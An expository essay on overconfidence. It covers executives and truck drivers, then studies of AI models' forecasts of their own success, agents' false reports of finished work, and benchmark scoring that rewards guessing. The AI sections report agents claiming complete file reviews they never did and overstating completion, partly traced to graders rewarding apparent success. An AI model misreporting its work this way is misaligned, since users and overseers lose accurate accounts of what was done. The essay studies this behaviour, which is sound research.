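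Boards may also cut options in response to executives' investment decisions. Athanasakou and her co-authors found that chief executives whose capital spending had been unusually high or low later received about 10% fewer options than others. They suggest that boards learn about their chief executives from such decisions, but make no claim about causes. If boards do cut options in response to overconfidence, that would weaken the exploitation hypothesis. A board that profits from an executive's optimism has little reason to cut her options when it sees more evidence of that optimism, unless it fears she will make reckless decisions.

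### Who becomes chief executive

Option pay may attract or retain overconfident managers, but boards also choose which managers to promote. In *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014) examined 1,907 internal promotions to chief executive at American companies between 1994 and 2011. Executives who held on to valuable options were more likely to be promoted than other executives at the same company, after allowing for differences in position, pay and length of service. Companies with more of these executives were also less likely to hire a chief executive from outside.

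The comparison avoids part of the problem Bayat and his co-authors raised, because candidates at the same company face the same share price, but they may have received their options at different times and with different exercise prices. Someone who expects to be promoted might also keep her options because she has plans for the company, or because selling would look disloyal.

Banerjee and his co-authors considered two reasons why boards might prefer overconfident executives. Their companies may need someone bolder, or the directors may be careless or pursuing aims of their own. The evidence gives some support to both. Slow-growing, low-risk companies were more likely to choose overconfident executives, but so were companies whose directors were busy or hard to remove, and companies that had made many acquisitions.

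On average, companies did about as well under overconfident appointees as under others. Large, low-risk companies did better with them, which suggests that some boards chose sensibly. Appointing an overconfident person did not significantly lower a company's value where directors were busy or hard to remove. It should have done so if the board had made a costly mistake.

These findings fit Goel and Thakor's model, in which overconfident managers win promotion because they take more risk and sometimes get lucky. They don't establish that luck explains the promotions. A closer test would need data on how risky each candidate's projects were, including those of candidates who weren't promoted. Highly overconfident chief executives were also more likely to be dismissed, according to Campbell and colleagues (2011), cited by Banerjee and his co-authors.

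### Oversight after Sarbanes-Oxley

A company with an overconfident chief executive might supervise her more closely instead of changing her pay. To test whether this helps, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014), in *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, compared companies' decisions before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, using about 22,000 company-years of data from between 1992 and 2012. As they describe it, the act required companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee, and required executives to personally certify their companies' financial reports.

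Before the act, overconfident chief executives invested more aggressively than their peers. Afterwards, they invested less, took less risk and paid higher dividends. Their acquisitions did better in the long run, and their companies' profits and market value improved relative to those of other companies.

Banerjee and his co-authors also looked at companies that had met the act's requirements before it passed, because other economic changes after 2002 could have explained a simple before-and-after difference. Overconfident chief executives at these companies did not change their behaviour in the same way, which supports the view that the new rules caused the change elsewhere. The results also held when the researchers measured confidence from press reports instead of from how executives handled their options.

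The improvement may not be due to independent directors alone, because the act also exposed executives to more personal liability. Companies also reduced the share of pay they gave in options, according to the 2014 draft on pay. The study doesn't show that anyone became less overconfident. Chief executives may have been just as confident in their plans but found it harder to get the board to approve them.

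### Truck drivers who forecast their own miles

None of these studies measured what executives expected. Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, collected forecasts from 895 newly trained drivers at a large American trucking firm. The firm paid drivers by the mile, at a rate that depended on how long they had worked there but did not rise with the miles they drove, so pay was linear, not convex.

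Every week for up to two years, drivers received a message on the truck's computer asking how many paid miles they expected to drive in the following pay week. The researchers promised not to share the answers with the firm, so drivers had little reason to exaggerate. On average, drivers answered 28% of the messages, but adjusting for who answered made little difference to the main results.

New drivers overestimated their weekly distance by about 500 miles, or a quarter of what they drove. After 100 weeks, they still overestimated it by 150 to 200 miles. The decline was similar among drivers who stayed at least 75 weeks, so it wasn't simply due to the most overconfident ones leaving. Forecasts were too high in about 65% of weeks, though some drivers judged themselves accurately on average.

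Drivers might have reported what they hoped to achieve instead of what they expected. Hoffman and Burks tested this with 272 drivers at another firm. They paid a random selection of them up to $10 a week for accurate forecasts, and later raised the maximum to $50 for some. The payments had no detectable effect. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but they do rule out one large enough to eliminate the average overestimate of about 250 miles, so most of these drivers probably believed much of what they reported.

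### Why drivers learned slowly

A driver's weekly distance depends on traffic, weather and the loads he is assigned, as well as on his skill. He should therefore give one bad week little weight, but he should learn from a long run of them. Hoffman and Burks fitted a model in which each driver starts with too high an expectation and revises it as the weeks pass. If *t* is the number of weeks he has learned from, the weight he gives to his average result is

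*t* × *S*² / (*t* × *S*² + *N*²).

Here *S* measures how much drivers differ in long-run ability, and *N* measures how much a driver thinks luck changes his distance from week to week. The rest of the weight stays on his original expectation. By the paper's estimates, *S* was 292 miles and luck varied the weekly distance by 708 miles, but drivers behaved as if *N* were 1,673 miles, so they attributed too much to luck.

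The model puts the average driver's initial overestimate at 674 miles. The table applies the formula to show how much of it should remain.

| Weeks of learning | Weight on results, as drivers behaved | Overestimate left | Weight with an accurate view of luck | Overestimate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 419 miles | 77% | 153 miles |
| 100 | 75% | 167 miles | 94% | 37 miles |

The 167-mile figure is close to the gap Hoffman and Burks observed after 100 weeks. Nobody told the drivers how far off their past forecasts had been, and they might have learned faster with that feedback. At the other firm, telling drivers that truckers tend to be overconfident lowered some forecasts, but the effect seemed to fade.

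Larkin and Leider disagree with Lukacs over whether people learn. The drivers did learn, as Lukacs would expect, but a substantial error lasted nearly two years, even with weekly results and a simple measure of output.

### Quitting and the profit from training

Among drivers who had done equally well so far, each extra 100 miles forecast was associated with about a 6% lower chance of quitting. Hoffman and Burks don't claim that the higher forecast caused drivers to stay. A driver who likes the work may be both more hopeful and more willing to put up with a bad month. The experiment at the other firm might have shown whether it did, but it changed forecasts too briefly to show an effect on quitting.

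The firm benefited especially when drivers stayed because it had paid about $2,500 to train each of them. In return, drivers had agreed to stay for a year or pay a penalty of $3,500 to $4,000, although the firm collected only about 30% of what those who left early owed. Hoffman and Burks used their model to simulate what would have happened if drivers had started with accurate expectations but the same pay and penalty.

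| | Drivers as they were | Half the initial overestimate removed | All of it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still employed at week 20 | 76% | 59% | 39% |
| Still employed at week 60 | 41% | 32% | 24% |
| Firm's profit per driver | $4,099 | $2,747 | $1,142 |
| Value to each driver | $56,856 | $58,461 | $59,448 |

Overconfidence accounted for nearly three-quarters of the firm's profit on each driver in the simulation. Without it, drivers gained about 5% because they left sooner when the job did not suit them. The profit figures cover the first 110 weeks and are net of training costs.

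The simulation, like the earlier argument about retention, assumes that drivers overestimated their prospects only in this job. The evidence mostly supports this assumption. Drivers' estimates of what they could have earned elsewhere were no higher than what similar people earned, and those who expected more from trucking did not expect much more from other work. Only 12% of leavers who answered an exit survey had gone to another long-haul trucking job, where they might have made the same mistake.

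Correcting the drivers' expectations might also have effects that the simulation leaves out. Some people would not take the job unless the firm paid more. The firm might also stop offering free training if new drivers left too soon for it to recover the cost, and then people who could have become good drivers might never be trained.

The drivers' pay was linear, so the study shows that overconfidence can help an employer retain workers without options or bonuses. It can't show whether convex pay, which can magnify errors about performance, would have kept more of them. Like a vesting date, the penalty for leaving early gave drivers a reason to wait until the year was up, and quitting jumped afterwards. But every driver faced the same penalty, so the data can't separate its effect on overconfident drivers from its effect on the others.

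Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2018) studied a setting closer to convex pay, in which store managers competed in a quarterly tournament. According to Hoffman and Burks, the managers tended to predict too high a rank for themselves, even after two or more years in the job. Those who had done badly in an earlier tournament also tended to remember doing better than they had. The researchers surveyed each manager only once, so they could not tell whether the tournament had attracted overconfident managers, kept them, or made managers overconfident.

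## Tests of AI systems: how well they predict their own success

Hoffman and Burks compared truck drivers' forecasts with their actual mileage for up to two years. Researchers can make the same comparison for an AI model in an hour by asking for the probability that it will succeed at a task, letting it try, and checking the result. They can also give many models identical tasks, and no participants are lost before the study ends. However, they can't pay a model for an accurate forecast, as Hoffman and Burks paid some drivers. They can only tell it that accuracy matters, and its answer may depend on how they word the question.

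### Forecasts for 1,140 coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama families. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short programming problems in Python. Each model read a problem and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt, without starting on a solution. It tried to solve the problem in a separate session. The instructions included a warning that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake.

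Some of these models can reason at length before they answer. Barkan and colleagues turned this off in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem in its hidden reasoning before predicting whether it would succeed. These experiments therefore test the models without one of their main abilities.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. In the Claude family, the more capable models were less overconfident and tended to be better at predicting which tasks they would solve, though most of them were still worse at this than several GPT and Llama models. The other two families showed no such trend, so a model that is better at programming is not necessarily better at predicting its own results.

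### Contracts that can lose money

In the second experiment, models had to act on their forecasts. A model could accept or decline a contract to solve a BigCodeBench task. The contract paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model received nine contracts in a row and could see its earlier decisions, solutions, results and profits. Its instructions were to maximise profit and treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

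Barkan and colleagues set the odds by using 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, can be arranged in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and the experiment used each arrangement once, so half of all contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, as would one that declined every contract. A model that could tell them apart perfectly would make an average of 50 cents per contract. Because the models had all solved or all failed each task, the experiment tests whether a model can recognise a hard task but provides little evidence of whether it knows its own particular strengths.

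Experience helped some models much more than others. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only slightly, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of its offers, and its profit rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

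The models that became profitable did so mostly by declining more contracts. They hardly improved at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. To see why declining more helps, suppose a model sees 100 contracts and assigns one of three forecasts to each.

| Stated chance of success | Contracts | Solvable | Profit from accepting them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 20 | $10 |
| 80% | 40 | 20 | $0 |
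| 65% | 30 | 10 | −$10 |

If the model acts on its forecasts, it accepts all three groups of tasks and makes no profit. If it used the true success rates of 67%, 50% and 33% instead, it would decline the last group and make $10. With perfect foresight, it would make $50, so correcting the overconfidence gains only a fifth of the possible profit. Gaining the rest would require better discrimination between the tasks it will complete and those it will fail.

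### Reasonable decisions from inflated probabilities

A model could lose money on these contracts because its forecasts were wrong or because it did not act on them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by its profit at the time. In each group, they looked for a cut-off forecast above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

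The cut-offs also show how each model weighed gains against losses. If a model with no profit so far accepts contracts only when its forecast is above 70%, it should be indifferent at exactly 70%. Writing *u* for the value it places on each level of profit,

0.7 × *u*(1) + 0.3 × *u*(−1) = *u*(0).

Only relative values matter, so we can set *u*(0) to 0 and *u*(1) to 1. Then *u*(−1) is about −2.3, which means that losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Repeating the step at other levels of profit gives the whole curve. Every model's curve rose with profit, as a rational decision maker's should, and every model was averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, and that the models did poorly because those probabilities were too high.

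Risk aversion partly offset the overconfidence. In the invented example, a model that accepted only contracts with forecasts above 90% would earn the full $10 without correcting any forecast. Barkan and colleagues use risk aversion to explain why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts led it to decline so many more contracts.

However, a model could appear averse to risk because the forecast it states is not the probability it acts on. A model that states an 80% chance of success but acts as if the chance were 50% would have the same high cut-off, and its real estimate may be closer to the truth. The models also gave the forecast and the decision in a single line of text, with the forecast first, so some of the agreement between them may come from a tendency to write consistent sentences. Asking for each in a separate session would be a stricter test.

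A success under these contracts also earns as much as a failure loses. Overestimating the chance of success by ten points therefore raises the profit a model expects by 20 cents, whether the true chance is 30% or 80%. The experiment shows how much money overconfidence loses a model that can accept or decline work, but not whether convex pay would attract the most overconfident models. Testing that would require giving models a choice the experiment didn't offer, between two ways of being paid for the same tasks, such as $1 for each success or $2.50 for two successes in a row and nothing otherwise.

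### Forecasts during longer tasks

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems in which a model has to find and fix a fault in an existing program. The model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own, such as reading files and running commands. Five OpenAI and five Claude models each attempted 499 of the problems, with up to 70 steps for each. They estimated their chance of eventually succeeding after every step, and again after submitting their work. They were told that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the problem, and that some problems might be impossible.

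Most models' forecasts did not improve as the models learned more about each problem, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after their first step.

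The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing problems they would solve from problems they would fail, and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on the problems they went on to solve. It rose more slowly on the ones they went on to fail, but it kept rising until the difference had largely disappeared. Several of these models distinguished the two somewhat better again when they reviewed their submitted work. The experiment allowed models to reason at length, but those that could do so did no better than the others.

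### What another copy of the model predicts

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. One agent did the work, and a separate agent running on the same model made the forecasts. The forecasting agent could read the program's files but not run or change anything. It made its first forecast before the work began, when it saw only the problem and the files. It made three more after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the steps, using the record of the work so far. It made the last when the work was done and it could see the finished change, known as a patch.

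| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | After a quarter | After half | After three-quarters | Finished patch | Finished patch, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts on finished patches were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Software tests can be faulty, so some patches that failed may have been correct. That would make a sound forecast look overconfident, but 38 of GPT's 65 failed patches would have to be correct to explain its whole overestimate.

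For all three models, forecasts made after seeing the finished patch were slightly worse at separating successes from failures than forecasts made before the work. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 problems, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the forecaster from the difficulty of the problem. In one case, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the fix depended on a technical name that would be hard to find. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

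Forecasts fell during the work, but the decline was almost no help in predicting which attempts would fail. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). A user who stopped an attempt whenever the forecast dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

By contrast, the Sonnet models in the earlier study grew more confident as they worked. The studies used different models and problems, and the forecaster was in a different position. An agent reporting on its own work may become more optimistic with each step it completes, whereas a fresh agent reading another agent's unfinished work may mark it down for being unfinished. Asking both agents about the same attempts could separate these explanations.

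The models' overconfidence doesn't seem to come from favouring their own work. On a subset of 25 problems, GPT and Gemini both gave GPT's patches a higher chance of success than Gemini's. A second opinion from a different model wouldn't have helped much. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction about success on 87% of the problems, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

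### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success reduced the overconfidence of all three models, but cost a little over twice as much. In one example, a patch for an online library catalogue failed after the ordinary reviewer had approved of its one-line change and given it an 85% chance. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would discard the new information.

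When a model succeeds a third of the time and usually predicts success, anything that lowers its forecasts will improve its calibration, even if the forecasts are no better informed. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the bug hunt lowered forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones. It lowered Gemini's forecasts by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These differences suggest that the search found real faults, but they could be due to chance.

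The bug hunt lowered GPT's forecasts by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, about the same as subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast. Platt scaling, a simple correction, worked much better. It fits a curve to past forecasts and results, then uses the curve to make new forecasts more realistic. This reduced the expected calibration error of GPT's ordinary forecasts from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the error with the bug hunt was 0.30. If Kaddour and colleagues fitted the curve to the same 100 problems they tested it on, the 0.01 overstates how well the correction would work on new problems.

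Recalibration can't help a user decide which patches to check. GPT's ordinary forecasts barely distinguish good patches from bad ones, so the corrected forecasts will mostly be close to its actual success rate of 35%. Forecasting 35% every time would give a Brier score of 0.23, better than GPT's 0.40 for ordinary review and 0.31 for the bug hunt. A constant forecast at the actual success rate would also do better for the other two models, scoring 0.17 for Gemini, whose own best score was 0.51, and 0.20 for Claude, whose best was 0.26. But a user needs past results to know the success rate, and a correction based on hard problems will be too pessimistic for easy ones.

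### False claims of finished work

The models in these two studies date from early 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released several new generations. Most of the evidence on the newer models concerns the reports that agents write when they stop work. An agent that reports without qualification that it has finished is in effect claiming to be almost certain that it has.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to check a company's billing software for security faults. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Although the models could take in all the files at once, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, they claimed to have read everything, and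 in another 28% they didn't mention the unread files. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Runs in which it read every file | Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed to be complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
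| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |

Grok made the fewest false statements of the five, but it usually let readers assume that an incomplete review was complete, so counting false statements alone would overstate its honesty. The more capable Claude and GPT models were no more likely than the less capable ones to disclose a gap.

The false claims also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

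These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse. For ordinary work, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate case, an agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done".

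Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. But users have more reason to challenge a false claim of success than a false admission of failure, so the sample probably exaggerates the share of errors that favoured the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build or improve other agents, avoids this problem by checking reports against records of the work. In the parts of the test where agents had to create or optimise another agent, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but if the errors were random, we would expect some to understate what the agent had done.

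### What is missing for the newest models

Neither Smyth and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues asked agents for probabilities, so their results can't show whether newer models have narrowed the gaps of 34 to 55 points that Kaddour and colleagues found. A false report of finished work is also a different kind of error from a poor forecast. An agent that says it has read a file it never opened is wrong about its own past actions, which it can check in its record, but it may have no way to check a prediction that its patch will work.

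Some papers from the second half of 2026 measure how well AI systems forecast their own success, mainly to test ways of improving those forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports that training reduced an agent's expected calibration error on simulated household tasks from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This suggests that an agent's forecasts may mostly reflect how hard a task looks.

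According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a form of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. The flags cover more than one kind of behaviour, so false claims of success may not have halved. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the system card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test of how often Astra states falsehoods, and that it omits even the number of questions.

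Honesty tests don't measure how well a model predicts its own success. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to say things it knows are false. A model that does badly on such a test could still forecast its own success accurately when nobody asks it to lie. To show whether self-assessment is improving, a developer would need to publish each model's average forecast, success rate and AUROC on the same tasks, along with the number of tasks.

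### Why the cause remains unknown

Most of these studies measure the gap between models' self-assessments and their results without varying the rewards used in training. Hathidara compared several training rewards, but all of them rewarded accurate confidence, so the results show that such rewards can reduce miscalibration but don't show which earlier reward, if any, produced it. Barkan and colleagues presented their contracts after training, as text in the instructions, so the contracts can't explain why the models were overconfident on the first one.

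Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work. If a grader sees only the final report, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to be complete, and the model will learn to leave the gap out. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also suggest that the problem could arise without any grader being fooled. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, training never teaches it the difference between finishing a task and saying it has. The model may then report longer tasks as finished when they aren't. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

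AI models might make overconfident forecasts even without a faulty reward. Moore and Healy showed that even a rational person can be expected to overestimate her score on an unusually hard quiz. An AI model could do the same on SWE-bench Pro, where the three tested models solved 22% to 35% of the problems. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' knowledge of their own abilities, notes that larger models are generally overconfident on difficult tasks, while smaller ones are overconfident on tasks of all kinds. The finding on larger models fits this explanation, but it would be more convincing if the same models underestimated themselves on easy tasks.

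It is also unclear whether the models' stated confidence reflects their internal estimates. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted whether three small models would succeed at programming tasks by analysing the models' internal activity. This worked better than methods that used only the models' output. A model may therefore contain information about its chances of success that it doesn't report. But the researchers found this information by comparing internal activity with known results, and the model may be unable to use it.

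To find out whether a reward makes models overconfident, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with and without that reward, then compare their forecasts. If the copies had similar internal signals of success but stated different levels of confidence, the reward would probably have changed what the model reports more than what it can detect.

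## Benchmark scoring and human ratings: what gets a model chosen

Developers often use test scores to choose between versions of a model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual scoring favours models that guess over models that admit ignorance. They want to explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state things that are false. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each invented an answer.

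### When guessing pays

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess beats abstaining whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers, because at least one of a finite list of possible answers must have some chance of being right. Someone who doesn't know a stranger's birthday still gains 1/365 of a point on average by guessing a date.

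If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 sets this threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With a penalty of 3, a model gains 0.2 points on average by answering when it has an 80% chance of being right, and loses 0.2 by answering when it has a 70% chance. A tester can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should again answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

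The proof addresses whether a model should answer, not how confident it should sound. A grader who checks only for the right name gives "It was Santa Anna" and "Santa Anna, but I'm only 10% sure" the same mark. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore penalizes abstention but has no effect on the confidence a model states when it answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". One of them, SWE-bench, counts an admission of uncertainty as a failure, just like a faulty patch. The exception was WildBench, in which an AI model marks replies to real users' requests out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains some errors, so an honest "I don't know" could still score less than a partly invented answer. *The Missing "I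 Don't Know"* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about four other widely used tests.

### Two models on the same questions

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then asked them again and told the models to guess if unsure.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
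| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right when told to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong when told to guess | 76.7% | 79.3% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins the first round, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. A small penalty for wrong answers, anything above about 0.08 points each, would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

The second round suggests that GPT-5-mini had abstained on the right questions. Telling it to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions, of which about six were right. That is roughly 10%, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give in the first round. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported a smaller accuracy gap from an earlier run, in which GPT-5-mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

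### Telling models what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", a question that states how the tester will score errors and abstentions. They tried it in February 2026 on four models from different developers, again using SimpleQA. They also examined whether scoring affects the appeal of a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they don't. The table shows the check's effect when the questions did not mention scoring. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the penalty for errors at which the check starts to raise a model's score.

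| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Check pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.3 |

The check cut errors by between a third and two-thirds, but it also lowered accuracy for all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

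When the questions stated the scoring, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining doesn't help when errors carry no penalty, so for that case Kalai and colleagues used a different check that picks the better of two answers and never abstains. The gain at zero therefore shows only that two attempts are better than one. A cautious model can still do well on an accuracy test that states its scoring, but only by following the instructions to stop being cautious.

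When each error lost 1 point, all four models scored higher with the check, even though they didn't know about the penalty. Telling them about it also let them adjust. Without the check, GPT-5's average score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so part of their usual guessing is a habit that instructions can change. Telling the models that errors carried no penalty hardly changed the accuracy of Gemini, GPT-5 or Grok, which suggests that they had already been guessing freely. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been holding back some correct answers.

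At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Under the instructions, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above those levels. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. It could also mean that the models estimated their chances reasonably but did not apply the rule properly. Asking each model for its probability of being right before it decided whether to answer would help to distinguish these explanations.

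Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 1 to 100 points. Models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points a question, while abstaining scores 0.

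In the Nature trial, higher stakes made models abstain more in all but one case. The type of question may explain why this differs from what Mohamadi and colleagues found. A model can recognise that an obscure fact is unfamiliar, but mathematical reasoning may look convincing even when it contains a mistake. Mohamadi and colleagues also stated a penalty, whereas Kalai and colleagues offered credit for abstaining, but a small comparison in the Nature article found that the two wordings worked about equally well.

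Less exact instructions can also shift a model's errors. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* that one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, hedged more and made fewer confident errors when the prompt praised caution than when it praised competence, even though the model's knowledge was the same in both cases.

### Do scores decide which models survive?

The proof shows only which behaviour scores best, but Kalai and colleagues also infer that scores decide which models and methods developers keep. They write that developers in effect optimise scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and algorithms. This is plausible, since Google and OpenAI both report results on several of the ten benchmarks when they release models, and a developer has an obvious reason to avoid a method that lowers the headline score. But the article contains no data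 on any developer's decision to release or discard a version. OpenAI's summary of the preprint is more cautious than the article's title. In it, OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but claims that scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

One of the article's best examples also counts against a strong form of the inference. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture by Kalai, reports that Anthropic has used a score that subtracts a point for each error. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported in March 2026 that xAI's Grok 4.20 abstained or gave only a partial answer on 78% of the questions it failed to answer correctly in one test, a record at the time. The same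 model trailed its main rivals by nine points on a general index of ability. Developers evidently care about errors as well as accuracy, at least sometimes.

Evidence that points the other way is weak too. The HalluHard test measures invented claims in realistic conversations. Two Chinese reasoning models did badly on it, though such models usually compete with the best on other benchmarks. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* says this raises the suspicion that their developers optimised them for benchmark scores. But the models may simply know less about law and medicine, two of the test's four subjects.

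Models can learn to produce false statements before any benchmark is used to select them. They first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and Kalai and colleagues show that this alone should lead to errors about facts with no pattern behind them. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Benchmark scoring could explain why these errors persist, but so could the rewards used in training. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that developers often train models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward favours guessing for the same reason a benchmark does, but it works by changing the model.

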